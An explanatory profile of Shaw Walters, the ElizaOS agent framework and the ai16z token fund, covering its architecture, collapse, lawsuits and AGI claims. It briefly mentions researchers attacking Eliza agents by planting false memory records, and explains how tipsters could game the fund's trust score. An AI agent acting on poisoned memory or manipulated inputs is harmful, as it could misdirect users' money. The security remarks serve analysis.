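# Shaw Walters's public views on open-source agents, decentralized AI and AGI

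## Who Shaw Walters is, and what Eliza and ai16z were

Shaw Walters is a programmer and entrepreneur who created Eliza, later renamed ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions such as posting a message, calling an online service or sending money, and ordinary software carries them out. Walters founded Eliza Labs, the company that developed Eliza. In October 2024 he also launched ai16z, a crypto fund that its makers presented as run by an AI agent.

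Since then Walters has argued on podcasts, at conferences and on the social network X that agents should be open source and belong to the people who use them. He usually contrasts this approach with that of centralized labs, companies such as OpenAI that train a model and control access to it. He has also often talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks that people do, though he has defined it in several ways. The fund's token has since lost nearly all its value, but the software is still in development.

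### From virtual worlds to agents

Walters came to agents from games and virtual worlds. The fullest account of those years is his own, from a January 2025 interview with the crypto research firm Delphi Digital, published in translation by ChainCatcher's *Top Dialogue*. By that account, he was the main developer of an open-source project, apparently for shared online spaces, until a partner removed him from its code repository and sold the project for $75 million. Walters said he was suing. The interview does not include the partner's version. He then became lead developer at Webaverse, a virtual-world project, where hackers stole the treasury and the team had to change course. His next project was Magic, a platform meant to let people who could not program build their own agents. Magic raised a seed round, and Walters built the first version of Eliza on the platform as the money ran low.

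### How an Eliza agent works

Walters likes to say that the framework is the body and the language model is the brain. Eliza has no model of its own. A developer downloads the code, connects it to a model and edits a character file, which contains the agent's biography, backstory, sample conversations and instructions on how to behave. The software gives the model this text along with whatever the agent has to answer, which gives the agent its personality. Connectors link the agent to platforms such as Discord and X. In a live session on X in October 2024, which the project summarized in its *ai16z Recap*, Walters described an agent that could post, reply, search X and write something new every few hours without a person prompting it.

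To give such an agent money, the developer only has to turn on a wallet plugin and paste in a private key, the secret code that authorizes payments from a crypto wallet.

Walters names three kinds of component that an agent needs to do more than chat, using the example of an agent that orders pizza. A provider fetches information, such as what the agent already has on file about the customer. An evaluator extracts the details the order needs from the conversation, such as a name and address. An action places the order. If the agent has no address on file, it can ask for one, and the evaluator extracts it from the reply before the action runs. Walters told Delphi that almost anything a person does by filling in a form on a website fits this pattern, and that his team already used it to manage liquidity positions (tokens that an owner deposits in a pool for others to trade against, in return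 for fees).

The example is accurate but incomplete. In an April 2026 development log, elizaOS (2026) mentioned a provider that feeds recent messages into the model's context and an evaluator that judges whether the agent has finished its task. Providers therefore supply much of the information the model uses to decide, well beyond a customer record, and evaluators can grade as well as extract. If the software saves what it extracts, a stranger's chat message can influence a payment days later. Researchers later attacked Eliza agents by planting false records in their memory.

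Eliza relies on a separate model to make choices, so it also works only as well as that model. Walters said the framework supports every model and can run entirely on a user's own machine. But in the same log, a developer kept getting errors because locally run models returned malformed text, and the software can carry out a model's choice only if it can read the format. A core contributor who goes by Odilitime recommended three families of open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) and said work on local support was continuing.

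Walters wrote Eliza in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, mainly because so many web and app developers already know it. That choice seems to have helped the project grow. It had about 400 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) a week after ai16z launched, and ChainCatcher counted more than 10,000 by the time of the Delphi interview. ChainCatcher also credited Eliza with about 60% of crypto agent development, but did not explain how that share was measured.

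### A fund with an agent at its head

ai16z was a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, on the Solana blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, and a token is a tradable unit recorded on it. A DAO holds money and makes decisions through tokens and programs on a blockchain, instead of the managers and legal charter of an ordinary fund. People joined ai16z by buying its token.

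The agent set the fund apart. Its name, Marc AIndreessen, and the fund's name were jokes about the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and his firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. Anyone holding enough tokens could pitch investments to the agent. It was to weigh each person's advice by how many tokens they held and how their earlier tips would have performed, a scheme Walters called a marketplace of trust. The fund would use eight percent of its profits to buy the token of a second Walters agent, a trading character named degenspartanai.

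In November 2024 ai16z billed itself as completely managed by an AI agent, Nelson (2024) reported for the news site CoinDesk. In its own notes from its first week, however, the project placed autonomous trading "in the near future" and planned to move from testing to virtual trades and then to live ones. Introducing himself on X that week, Walters wrote that the stated goal was to beat the real Andreessen, but that the real goal was to "give everyone autonomous systems which everyone in their community can trust."

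Ownership of ai16z tokens, and the influence that came with it, was very concentrated at first. A supporter known as Elijah said he put in 80 SOL, Solana's currency, and found that he owned 17% of the supply. At the $75,000 fundraising target, that share would have cost around $13,000. Elijah later pledged 11% of the supply to a fund for developers and creators and kept 5%.

Andreessen Horowitz did not back ai16z, though some podcast pages describe it as a backer. Marc Andreessen joked about the project on X in its first days, which helped push the token's total value to about $90 million and may have added to the confusion. Walters called the name a "playful reference", according to The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS*, and Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto arm, said the firm had asked ai16z to change the name because people were getting confused.

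### What happened to ai16z

The main dates are these:

- 24 October 2024: ai16z launched on daos.fun, a site for starting such funds. The target of $75,000 comes from IQ.wiki's *Shaw Walters*.
- 2 January 2025: the token peaked. Castro (2026), in *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement*, put its total value at $2.6 billion; other accounts say $2.5 billion.
- 26 January 2025: Walters announced on the project's Discord server that ai16z would become ElizaOS. The token kept its old ticker.
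- September 2025: the project announced that holders could exchange ai16z tokens for new ELIZAOS ones. The old token had by then fallen about 96% from its peak.
- 4 February 2026: the exchange window closed.
- April 2026: Walters announced that Eliza Labs was shutting down. He cited a worsening market, missed revenue targets and a treasury heading toward zero.
- 4 August 2026: Walters declared the token dead and said that the foundation behind it was winding down, after a settlement with token holders who had sued.

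The exchange diluted ai16z holders' stakes, which was the lawsuit's complaint. Holders received six ELIZAOS for each ai16z token, but the total supply grew tenfold, from 1.1 billion to 11 billion, according to CoinMarketCap's *elizaOS price*. Even if every holder had swapped every token, they would together have received 6.6 billion, or 60% of the new supply. Someone with 1% of the old supply therefore ended up with 0.6% of the new one. Bankless, a crypto media company, welcomed the project's move to the Ethereum blockchain but wrote that Eliza still needed to make the new token's role clear.

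Reports of the token's final value differ by a factor of seven, apparently because two tokens were trading. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* gave about $305,000, which fits the old token, ai16z. CoinGecko's *AI16Z Price*, from shortly after the announcement, shows 1.1 billion ai16z tokens at about $0.0002 each, worth $225,743 in total after an 18% fall in a week. The other reported figure, $2.1 million, would require a price roughly nine times higher, so it cannot be for ai16z. It does fit ELIZAOS, which had 8.86 billion tokens in circulation in May 2026, worth $8.75 million in total. A further drop of about three quarters over the summer would bring that to $2.1 million.

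So $2.1 million is most likely the value of the successor token and the better measure of where the project ended up. The $305,000 figure is a poor comparison with the whole project's $2.5 billion peak because it values a token the project had already replaced. It is also rather notional, since it multiplies the latest price by the entire original supply, when only about $3,600 worth of the old token was traded in a day. Both figures are more than 99.9% below the peak.

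### After the token

The company, the foundation and the code had similar names but different fates in 2026. When Eliza Labs closed in April, Walters promised to continue Eliza as an open-source community project. Later that month, elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026) recorded that the foundation was still funded and responsible for the token. By August the foundation had handed over its remaining treasury in the settlement. "I am never letting a token come close to Eliza again," Walters wrote in a post quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026).

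In the same post he said that he was starting over "since I own the IP", which is slightly at odds with the April promise of a community project. This may not matter much to users in practice, since Eliza's MIT license lets anyone copy, change and sell the existing code. But it is relevant to what "community-owned" meant once the community's token was worthless.

Castro reported that Walters was now raising capital, though not for which legal entity, and that he wanted to work with robotics and hardware companies. The project now describes Eliza as an "agentic operating system", with an app, a cloud service and versions of Linux and Android, which makes it much broader than a toolkit for people making Discord bots. The project has also changed how it pays outsiders. elizaOS's *eliza.army*, a contributor program that opened on the day of the announcement, offers a pool of $10,000 a month for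 accepted work on the code, paid in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. A public leaderboard scores contributors, but the points do not decide who gets paid, and the program had not yet settled on a rule for dividing the pool.

### How good the record is

Walters has spoken publicly mainly on X, in posts and long live audio sessions. He has also appeared on the podcasts Bankless and Unchained, in the Delphi interview, and at the conferences Consensus, Token2049 and ETHDenver. The surviving record is patchy because many of the podcasts are easiest to find as show notes or summaries, and conference pages have little more than a stock biography.

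The Delphi interview is long and detailed, but its English text is a translation of a Chinese translation. Webaverse appears as "Webiverse", and Walters looks forward to Eliza reaching 100 stars on GitHub, although the interview's introduction puts the count above 10,000. The text is a fair guide to his arguments but a poor guide to his wording. The notes on the X sessions are first-hand but extremely terse. For example, the entry for 27 October 2024 includes "Rejecting corporate frameworks" under "Ethics" but doesn't explain the reasoning.

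The best records of his own words are posts that reporters copied, such as those of August 2026, and a few direct interviews. Even in these, his tone can be hard to interpret. In December 2024 Eliza Labs agreed to fund research at Stanford University under the computer scientists David Mazières and Dan Boneh, a serious arrangement by most standards. Walters told a Blockworks reporter who called to ask about it, "This is the funniest possible thing." The outlet still described him as an anonymous founder with the single name Shaw.

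## The case for open-source, community-owned AI against centralized labs

Walters argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so independent developers can build on them without training their own, and can offer things that cautious labs refuse to. He made most of this technical argument in the Delphi interview of January 2025. He also argues that ordinary people should own AI projects through tokens, because wages will not last. He made this economic argument most bluntly to CoinDesk in May 2025.

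### Why not train a rival model

Walters told Delphi that the model would not be what set an Eliza agent apart. Training one from scratch could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would pit a small team against Meta, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, all chasing the same benchmarks. Meta was already giving its models away to win market share, and xAI was releasing each old version as a new one came out. A common complaint was that agents were only wrappers around ChatGPT. Walters replied, in ChainCatcher's translation, that a website is likewise a wrapper around HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, and that what matters is whether anyone pays for the product.

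Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, takes few resources by contrast. Walters said he could start fine-tuning Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, in five minutes with one command. The hard part is collecting and cleaning the examples. By default, Eliza used Hermes, a version of Llama that the AI company Nous Research had fine-tuned on data chosen to differ from OpenAI's.

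Walters preferred Hermes because it refused fewer requests. He argued that OpenAI makes its models overly cautious and bland because it is a single company under political pressure from government, while many open-source developers working separately can give people what they ask for. His main example was the 2024 US election. He said that ChatGPT had long answered "Biden" when asked about it, and he saw this as a political choice. The answer may instead have come from the model's training data, which would include Biden's win in the previous election but not the 2024 result if the model was trained before the vote.

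He also pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that users wanted an "adult mode". But OpenAI could respond by relaxing its rules, and open developers would then lose that advantage. The argument about control is stronger, because a lab can change or withdraw its model at any time, while nobody can take back an open-weight model that a developer has already downloaded.

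Although Walters opposed the labs in some respects, he hoped they would train on Eliza's public code so that their models would learn to write new plugins for it. He also expected AGI to come from a mix of approaches.

### What Walters means by AGI

Delphi Digital's *AI Agents*, an undated recap of a podcast panel, reports his earliest known forecast, which was that AGI would arrive within 18 months. The recap calls his project ai16z. If the panel took place while the project still had that name, the 18 months ended between April and July 2026.

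In the January 2025 interview he said that AGI would essentially take the form of the internet, with a great many agents, each with its own specialty and many with different owners, that together look like a superintelligence. He also thought these agents would keep one another in check. This definition favors his case against centralized labs, since no lab could build such a system alone. In the same answer he gave a more ordinary definition of AGI as an agent that can operate a computer as a person does, with a good memory and eventually a robot body. Later in the interview he described AGI as the stage at which agents write and review their own code faster than people can, which he said was perhaps less than two years away.

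In a May 2025 interview with Jeff Wilser for CoinDesk, Walters joked that his favorite definition of AGI was "the thing that computers can't do yet." Wilser replied that AGI would then always be out of reach. In February 2026 Walters said that "we're at the inflection point where we have AGI."

The evidence had changed by then. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129 on it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scores 155. That gap is 26 points, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, meaning it completes about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person that long. If AGI means an agent that can work at a computer as a person does, Walters had good reasons to think it was much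 closer than it had been a year earlier.

But his definition of AGI had also changed. Nobody can "have" AGI in the sense he gave Wilser, and in the internet sense it arguably already existed in 2025. Under the computer-operator definition, his February statement fits the 18-month forecast and is a little early. That reading is generous, because Delphi's recap of the forecast doesn't define AGI.

### Borrowed models

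An obvious objection is that Eliza's independence from large companies depended on a model that one of them, Meta, had paid for. Walters responded that he would rather work with partners like Nous than compete with them, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because Nous had also started from Meta's model.

So it matters whether companies keep releasing open models. Meta has become less reliable in this respect. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, the model Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Chinese developers have more than made up for it. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Mozilla also noted that Washington had debated a ban that summer but decided against it. Walters was right that good models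 would be plentiful, but the supply still depends on a few large companies and the governments with authority over them.

These models also trail the closed ones, by an amount that depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind, so the gap has been fairly stable. Epoch AI puts the average gap for 2026 at four months.

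*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, is less encouraging. It put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose data are not publicly accessible. The private figure is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Walters gave the Delphi interview that month, so he was describing the market at an unusually good time for open models.

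Open models' lag of a few months behind closed ones hardly matters for most of what Eliza agents were doing in 2025, such as chatting on Discord. Mozilla estimates that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, as one would expect of a commodity. The lag matters more at the top of the market. The newsletter Interconnects argued that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up", and its author still pays for a closed model. Models become commodities for some tasks before others, and the labs earn their money on the tasks that open models cannot do yet.

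Walters concedes that fully decentralized AI does not exist, and that running a model on one's own machine comes closest. According to *Shaw + Polygon Labs Interview*, ElizaOS's notes on a January 2025 conversation, he recommended starting with local models and adding cloud services as needed. Running models locally also means giving up the most capability. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model was only three points behind the leading closed model in September 2026, but the best that fits on a single server was ten points behind, and the best for a single graphics chip was 23 points behind.

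Even a local model is only partly open. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and found that none included the required information about training data. The owner of such a model can run and alter it, but cannot rebuild it or find out what data it was trained on.

### Eliza Labs v. X Corp.

Many of Eliza's agents also depended on X to interact with people. Walters had told Delphi that OpenAI would never let anyone build an agent that connects to X. But in June 2025, X itself suspended his account and that of Eliza Labs.

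Walters said the relationship had started well, with meetings at X's headquarters in February about working together. Eliza Labs was already paying X more than $20,000 a year, according to CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization*. X then demanded that it buy an enterprise license for $600,000 a year. The suspensions came a few weeks later without warning, according to the Eliza Labs complaint quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk's X over alleged anticompetitive actions*. Walters said X then asked for documentation and implementation details as a condition of reinstatement, and later stopped replying. In July xAI released Ani, an AI companion character.

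Walters and Eliza Labs sued X in federal court in San Francisco on 27 August 2025, under the section of US antitrust law that forbids monopolization. They accused X of copying them and of excluding them. The copying claim looks weaker. Squiffs reports in *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X* that they alleged X had pressed them for technical information from June through August, but xAI had already released Ani in July. Eliza's code was also public, under a license that let xAI use it without asking.

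The exclusion claim is harder to dismiss. MLex (2025), a legal news service, quoted the plaintiffs' description of the license as a "pretextual barrier designed to exclude nonprofits, small developers, and open-source competitors". A developer who loses access to a closed model can switch to an open one within days, but one who loses access to X cannot take its users to another platform.

PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that X did not immediately comment on the suit. X may have had ordinary reasons for being strict with agents. Walters himself complained in the Delphi interview about bots that reply to people uninvited, and said he blocked them all and wanted everyone else to do the same. He also said that X and xAI had just sued Apple and OpenAI over the same kind of conduct alleged in the suit against X.

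X won the first dispute in court, over where to hold the case. It had set the venue as well as the platform's rules. Since November 2024, its terms of service had required anyone suing it in federal court to do so in the Northern District of Texas, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) explained. A California judge enforced that clause in October 2025, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). Eliza Labs added xAI to the complaint in November and kept contesting the transfer.

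The case then ended abruptly, with the two sides agreeing to drop all claims, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents*. According to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025), in late December the Texas court granted Eliza Labs' own motion to dismiss the antitrust claims with prejudice, which means the company cannot bring them again. No court decided whether X had broken the law. By August 2026 Walters was posting on X again.

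The dispute supports Walters's general complaint about centralized power, but it also shows a gap in his remedy, since open code and open models did nothing to get his account back. He seems to recognize this. The February 2026 episode notes from GreenPill (2026), a crypto podcast, include a segment on getting banned from centralized platforms, followed by one on what decentralized social networks still lack.

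### Tokens as funding and ownership

In Walters's plan, tokens would both fund open-source AI projects and give them community owners. He told Delphi that most people cannot invest in a company like OpenAI until it goes public, when much of the gain has already been made. Until then, venture capitalists choose what to fund, and they may overlook projects outside their own circles. With a token, anyone can back a project from its first days. If the project does well, the token's price rises, which helps pay for more development and raises the price again. Because the code is open, a competent outsider can check that the product is real.

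He also made the case in more political terms, saying in the Polygon interview, "Nobody's coming to save us. We have to save ourselves." In the same interview, he argued for launching tokens in ways that avoid concentrated ownership, which ai16z's own launch had not done. The chapter list of The Defiant's interview with him, *The System is Fcked and Immoral; Crypto Can Break It*, includes several entries on opening startup investment to the public and one that describes current crypto markets as casinos.

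Open source and ownership are in tension. If anyone can copy the software for free, a token named after it doesn't give its holder anything that customers have to pay for. ai16z was planning a launchpad, a site where people could start new agents with their own tokens, and Walters expected others to copy it as soon as the team published the code. He thought the token plan at the time might last six months, after which the project would need to invest in ventures with revenue and use some of the proceeds to buy back tokens.

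That could have worked with enough revenue, but not enough came in. The software could be useful, and even popular, without the token being worth anything. When Eliza Labs closed, community members were complaining about the disconnect between the software's development and the token's value, according to elizaOS's log.

By August, Walters had dropped this half of the argument, at least for Eliza. Castro reported that Walters would return to crypto only when its culture had matured. He kept the other half of the argument, promising to keep "going where the big corps won't go" in a post quoted by The Block.

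### A world of investors

Walters hoped tokens would do much more than fund software. He told Wilser that AI would automate every job and that this was good, because "any work that I can get a robot to do is beneath me." He predicted that people would look back on wage labor much as they now do on slavery, and would spend their time on their passions and on spiritual questions. He said that rich people mostly don't have jobs and live by investing, and that in a world "where we're all investors, and nobody's a worker," everyone else would have to do the same.

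Crypto serves here both as something for people to own and as money for agents to spend. Walters said it is hard to give an agent a PayPal account, whereas a developer who wants 10,000 crypto wallets for a game can simply generate them. This is convenient, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to hold a particular project's token, because an agent can pay in a dollar-linked token such as USDC.

The idea that owning tokens could replace a wage rests on sound logic, since if nobody earns wages, income has to come from owning things or from someone who shares. But at a return of 4% a year, a household that needs $40,000 a year has to start with $1 million, and most people who lose their jobs will not have it. When Wilser asked what people would do all day, Walters told him to imagine having received an airdrop, a free handout of tokens, that had grown to $80 million. This example assumes people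 already have the tokens, but somebody has to hand out the first stake. If a government does it, the scheme is close to a universal basic income, which the GreenPill notes also list among the topics Walters discussed.

A token's return can come from a project's revenue, as a share's does, or from selling the token to someone else at a higher price. Only revenue can support a whole population, because one trader's profit from overpriced tokens is another's loss. Walters had evidence that most people would lose money. His team had tracked the tips that people posted in group chats and on Twitter, and he told Delphi that a few people were very good at it while most were poor or easily swayed. Broad funds would spare people from picking tokens, but a fund still needs assets that earn something. Someone who put $1,000 into ai16z at its peak in January 2025, and later swapped it for the new token,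 had less than a dollar left by August 2026.

A deeper problem is that the two arguments undercut each other. If AI models and agents become cheap commodities, as Walters expects, they won't leave much profit for token holders to share. People would benefit from lower prices, but the profits would go to the owners of whatever stays scarce, such as chips, electricity and land. A token tied to a free software framework gives its holders no claim on those assets.

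## Agents running funds and organizations, and the charge of hype

Unlike the free software, ai16z offered something to own, a treasury that an AI was supposed to invest. Buyers on daos.fun put up money for a fixed period. If the fund did well, they could redeem their tokens for its assets at the end, or sell them earlier. ai16z was due to expire on 24 October 2025, a year after its creation, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024).

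The team planned to train a model on Andreessen's writings, according to ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024). The agent would eventually run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into, and generate its private keys there so that no developer could take the money. At launch, however, the agents ran on test servers and developers' own computers, according to ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024). By early 2025 the project's website, ElizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, described ai16z as "the first DAO led by AI agents", with more than $25 million, and listed its investment area as "Memes, for now."

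### How the marketplace of trust works

The agent was supposed to get its investment ideas from token holders and learn whose ideas were any good. ElizaOS's *Trust Engine*, the project's documentation, and Walters's own descriptions give roughly this sequence:

1. Someone posts a token's blockchain address in a chat and says how confident they are. The language model turns the message into a structured record of who recommended what.
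2. The software checks the token for warning signs, such as suspicious trading volume or a rug pull, in which a token's makers run off with the buyers' money.
3. It logs a trade on paper, with a buying price and later a selling price, without spending anything.
4. The result changes that person's trust score, which runs from 0 to 100.
5. When the same person posts another tip, the score helps determine how much the agent spends on it.

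The score is a weighted sum of five numbers between 0 and 1, multiplied by 100. Here is an example for two people who have each made ten tips. The weights come from the documentation, but the people and their results are invented.

| Component | Weight | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tips that made money | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Average return, rescaled | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
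| Low risk | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Recent activity | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trust score | | 73 | 41 |

The documentation does not give the formula for the size of a purchase. If the agent could spend up to $1,000 and scaled that amount by the score, it would spend $730 on Ana's next tip and $410 on Ben's. If Ana's tip then lost money, her success rate would fall from 7 in 10 to 7 in 11, which would lower her score by about two points if nothing else changed.

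That is a small penalty for someone who builds up a good record and then uses it to sell the fund a worthless token. Walters's team said that a person would lose far more trust over a failed tip if they had expressed high confidence in it, but the published formula has no separate term for confidence.

The scheme also doesn't reliably separate skill from luck. The formula uses the share of tips that succeed without accounting for the number of tips, so someone whose only tip was lucky earns the full 30 points for success. If 1,000 people each made five tips that were no better than coin flips, about 31 would get all five right and look like excellent traders.

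It also cannot distinguish a good prediction from a tip that moves the price. The documentation sets the minimum liquidity, the money available to trade against, at $1,000. Suppose a pool holds $500 of SOL and $500 worth of some token. Under the usual pricing rule, which keeps the product of the two quantities constant, a $100 purchase raises the token's price by 44%. A tipster who already owned the token could sell to the people following the tip, and might also get a better trust score. The paper trade would also overstate the tip's return, because a real buyer spending $100 would pay an average of 20% more than the price quoted beforehand.

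The project's documentation acknowledged some of these problems. *Marc AIndreeson*, a page describing the agent, listed gaming and collusion among the risks and proposed audits and anomaly detection. The *Trust Engine* documentation sets a minimum of 100 holders and bars tokens where one holder has more than 20%, which would help, but its sample code never applies either limit.

### What Walters said about trading agents

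On 10 December 2024 Walters recorded an interview with the crypto publication Decentralised.co. "AIs are going to invest all of the money," he said, according to notes on the *DCo Podcast*. He did not say when this would happen.

Bankless' *One Billion AI Agents* (2024) came out the next day. According to Yuliya's translated summary, *Dialogue with Shaw, founder of ai16z* (2024), Walters said there that the AI Marc was already trading in a closed test and managed about $8 million in 800 different tokens. Decentralised.co's *Ep 28- From Mixing Music to Teaching Computers to Trade* put the DAO's treasury at $21 million, so the agent may have controlled only part of it.

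In January 2025 Walters told Delphi that language models were not suited to trading directly. In ChainCatcher's translation, he said an agent could certainly buy and sell tokens automatically but would not necessarily make money. He thought models were better at turning chat into usable data, and could make reasonable judgments if given good market information. He had seen some AI systems reach a success rate of 41%, which he called quite good. Whether it is good depends on the size of the wins, since at 41% the average win has to be about 1.4 times the average loss to break even.

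By October 2025, Walters was advising people not to give an agent money and expect a profit. In early 2026, he told BlockchainGamer.biz in *Eliza Labs’ Shaw on AI agents, building AI RuneScape and P(doom)* that people in crypto wanted agents that could trade, but "they're really bad at it" because the models had almost no training data on trading.

The December forecast is consistent with these later statements, since AIs could end up investing all of the money even if the agents of 2026 were poor traders. But the project's description of its fund at the time did conflict with what Walters was saying. In early 2025 its website said that agents used the DAO's assets "to execute precise trade strategies", shortly after he had told Delphi that language models were unsuited to the job.

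The two could be reconciled if people supplied the ideas, a model read the chats, and ordinary code placed the trades. The marketplace of trust would then do what the model couldn't. This is a sensible design, but the investment skill would belong to the people giving tips, which is quite different from an AI version of a famous investor.

Walters proposed to fix the lack of training data with Babylon, a simulation that grew out of his suspension from X. His team built its own social network, filled it with AI agents and added prediction markets, where participants bet on future events. The agents could collaborate, collude, scam each other and spread disinformation, and anyone could enter their own agent. Walters hoped to show that the agents improved with practice, which would suggest a path to agents that could trade memecoins or stocks, but he did not yet have that result when he described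 the project.

I am less sure than Walters that data is the main obstacle. A profitable trading pattern tends to disappear once enough people use it, and agents that learn to beat other agents in Babylon may have learned only how those agents behave. Still, finding this out in a simulation costs much less than finding it out with a fund.

People have started giving agents money anyway. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites Robinhood's report that nearly 100,000 accounts for trading by agents hold over $100 million, an average of roughly $1,000 each. This is some support for Walters's forecast about who will do the investing, but as the review points out, it is no evidence that the agents choose good trades.

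### What the agent did and what people did

In October 2024, Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that humans ran every supposed AI fund on daos.fun, including ai16z. The charge looks correct for that month, since ai16z's own notes described autonomous trading as something still to come. But Protos misstated the fund's peak assets as $96 million, which was the total value of its tokens. According to The Block, the fund itself held around $1 million, mostly in Walters's other token.

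What happened after that is less clear. The *Marc AIndreeson* page describes an automated selling program. When a token's daily trading volume was below $500,000, the program sold at most $500 worth at a time, at least five hours apart. Above that volume, it waited for someone to buy and then sold an amount equal to 20–40% of their purchase. It then put 70% of the profits into ai16z's own token. This may be good automation, but a short script could do it without a language model.

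The best outside evidence comes from *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), which draws on the blockchain records of funds like ai16z and interviews with the Eliza team. All three researchers work at crypto firms, Pantera Capital or Ava Labs, so they are hardly hostile to the industry. They classed ai16z's agent as one of only three in a sample of ten that actively traded pooled money. But they could not tell whether software or a person had started any given trade, because a blockchain doesn't record who decided on a transaction. The Eliza team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, which matches what Walters had been saying.

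By their figures, the treasury peaked at about $23 million and the token's total value at $2.7 billion, so the treasury held less than one cent of assets for each dollar of token value. By the end of November 2025, the treasury held $138,957.

Yu and colleagues nevertheless found that it had made a substantial profit. I would give this finding little weight, because their method treats any fall in a wallet's balance as a sale at that day's price. Moving tokens to another wallet can therefore look like a profitable trade. The profit may be real, but it doesn't show that the agent was good at investing.

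The token's buyers did worse. Of 323,320 wallets, about 67% lost money and 26% made a profit. The median loss was only $3.93, but one wallet gained $158.2 million and another lost $75.5 million. The top 1% of winners, 844 wallets, took about 84% of the gains.

The second agent, degenspartanai, also took longer than its supporters expected. In September 2025, ElizaOS (2025) recorded growing impatience that the agent was still in beta after nearly a year. Humans also made the biggest decisions about ai16z, such as renaming it and replacing its token.

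### Agents inside organizations

Walters also had plans for agents beyond trading, and told Bankless that he wanted to put AI into the DAO itself. His community had grown to about 13,000 people on Discord in six weeks, with some 30,000 token holders, and it mostly trusted a core group of builders to make decisions. He expected that group to get more proposals than it could handle as the community grew.

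His solution was an AI that would help people improve weak proposals and would reject those that did not fit the project's direction, so that human reviewers saw only a few. Eventually, agents would run the whole organization, from greeting newcomers to approving payments. He also wanted AI to help assess contributions such as code, documentation and translation, so that rewards would go to people doing the work.

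A filter would help with the information overload, but somebody has to define the project's direction for the filter, and that person gains a lot of power over which ideas get considered.

The filter also does not address an older problem with DAOs. As Fortune (2026) explained, votes are usually weighted by tokens held, so a few large owners can decide everything, which critics call "decentralization theater". Walters complained to Bankless that DAOs reward people for holding tokens and are hard for newcomers to get into. Yet ai16z's agent was designed to give more weight to people with more tokens.

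The organizational agent Walters described in May 2025 was much more modest, and more convincing. Eliza Labs then had about 20 people writing code and 20 Discord channels, and he did not have time to read most of the chats. He told CoinDesk that a bot asked every employee each day what they were working on and summarized the discussions. Errors in a summary can mislead a manager, but they are easier to correct than a mistaken payment.

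He also expected agents to take over Eliza's development, with some writing code and others reviewing it. In the Delphi interview he pointed to Reality Spiral, a project whose agents were already submitting changes on GitHub.

The part of this forecast about writing code has held up well, at least in his own work. In early 2026 he said he could code 50 times faster than before, and an agent was building part of a game while he gave the interview. He expected his programming ability to stop mattering within a year. He still told the agent what to build, though, and his examples were all about writing code rather than whether agents could be trusted to review it.

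### The class action

In April 2026 a token buyer named Gorka Pikabea sued Walters, Eliza Labs, the DAO and Sebastian Quinn-Watson in federal court in New York, proposing to represent everyone who had bought the token since launch. The complaint mainly alleged that insiders had controlled a fund they sold as autonomous. It also accused them of exploiting Andreessen's name, diluting holders when they replaced the token, and diverting money to insiders, according to Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud*.

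ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* lists six legal claims, covering deceptive practices, false advertising, unfair competition, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. Headlines called the alleged conduct fraud, but negligent misrepresentation, for example, does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive.

Some of the allegations look weak. The project's software was real and people used it, but the complaint treated its code repositories and hundreds of contributors as part of a facade.

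The charge about autonomy is harder to dismiss. In his introduction on X, recorded in *ai16z week1*, Walters wrote that the fund "is led by an AI version of Marc Andreessen", but according to the project's notes from the same week, autonomous trading was still to come. A careful buyer could have found those notes, so a court would have had to decide what an ordinary buyer was likely to believe.

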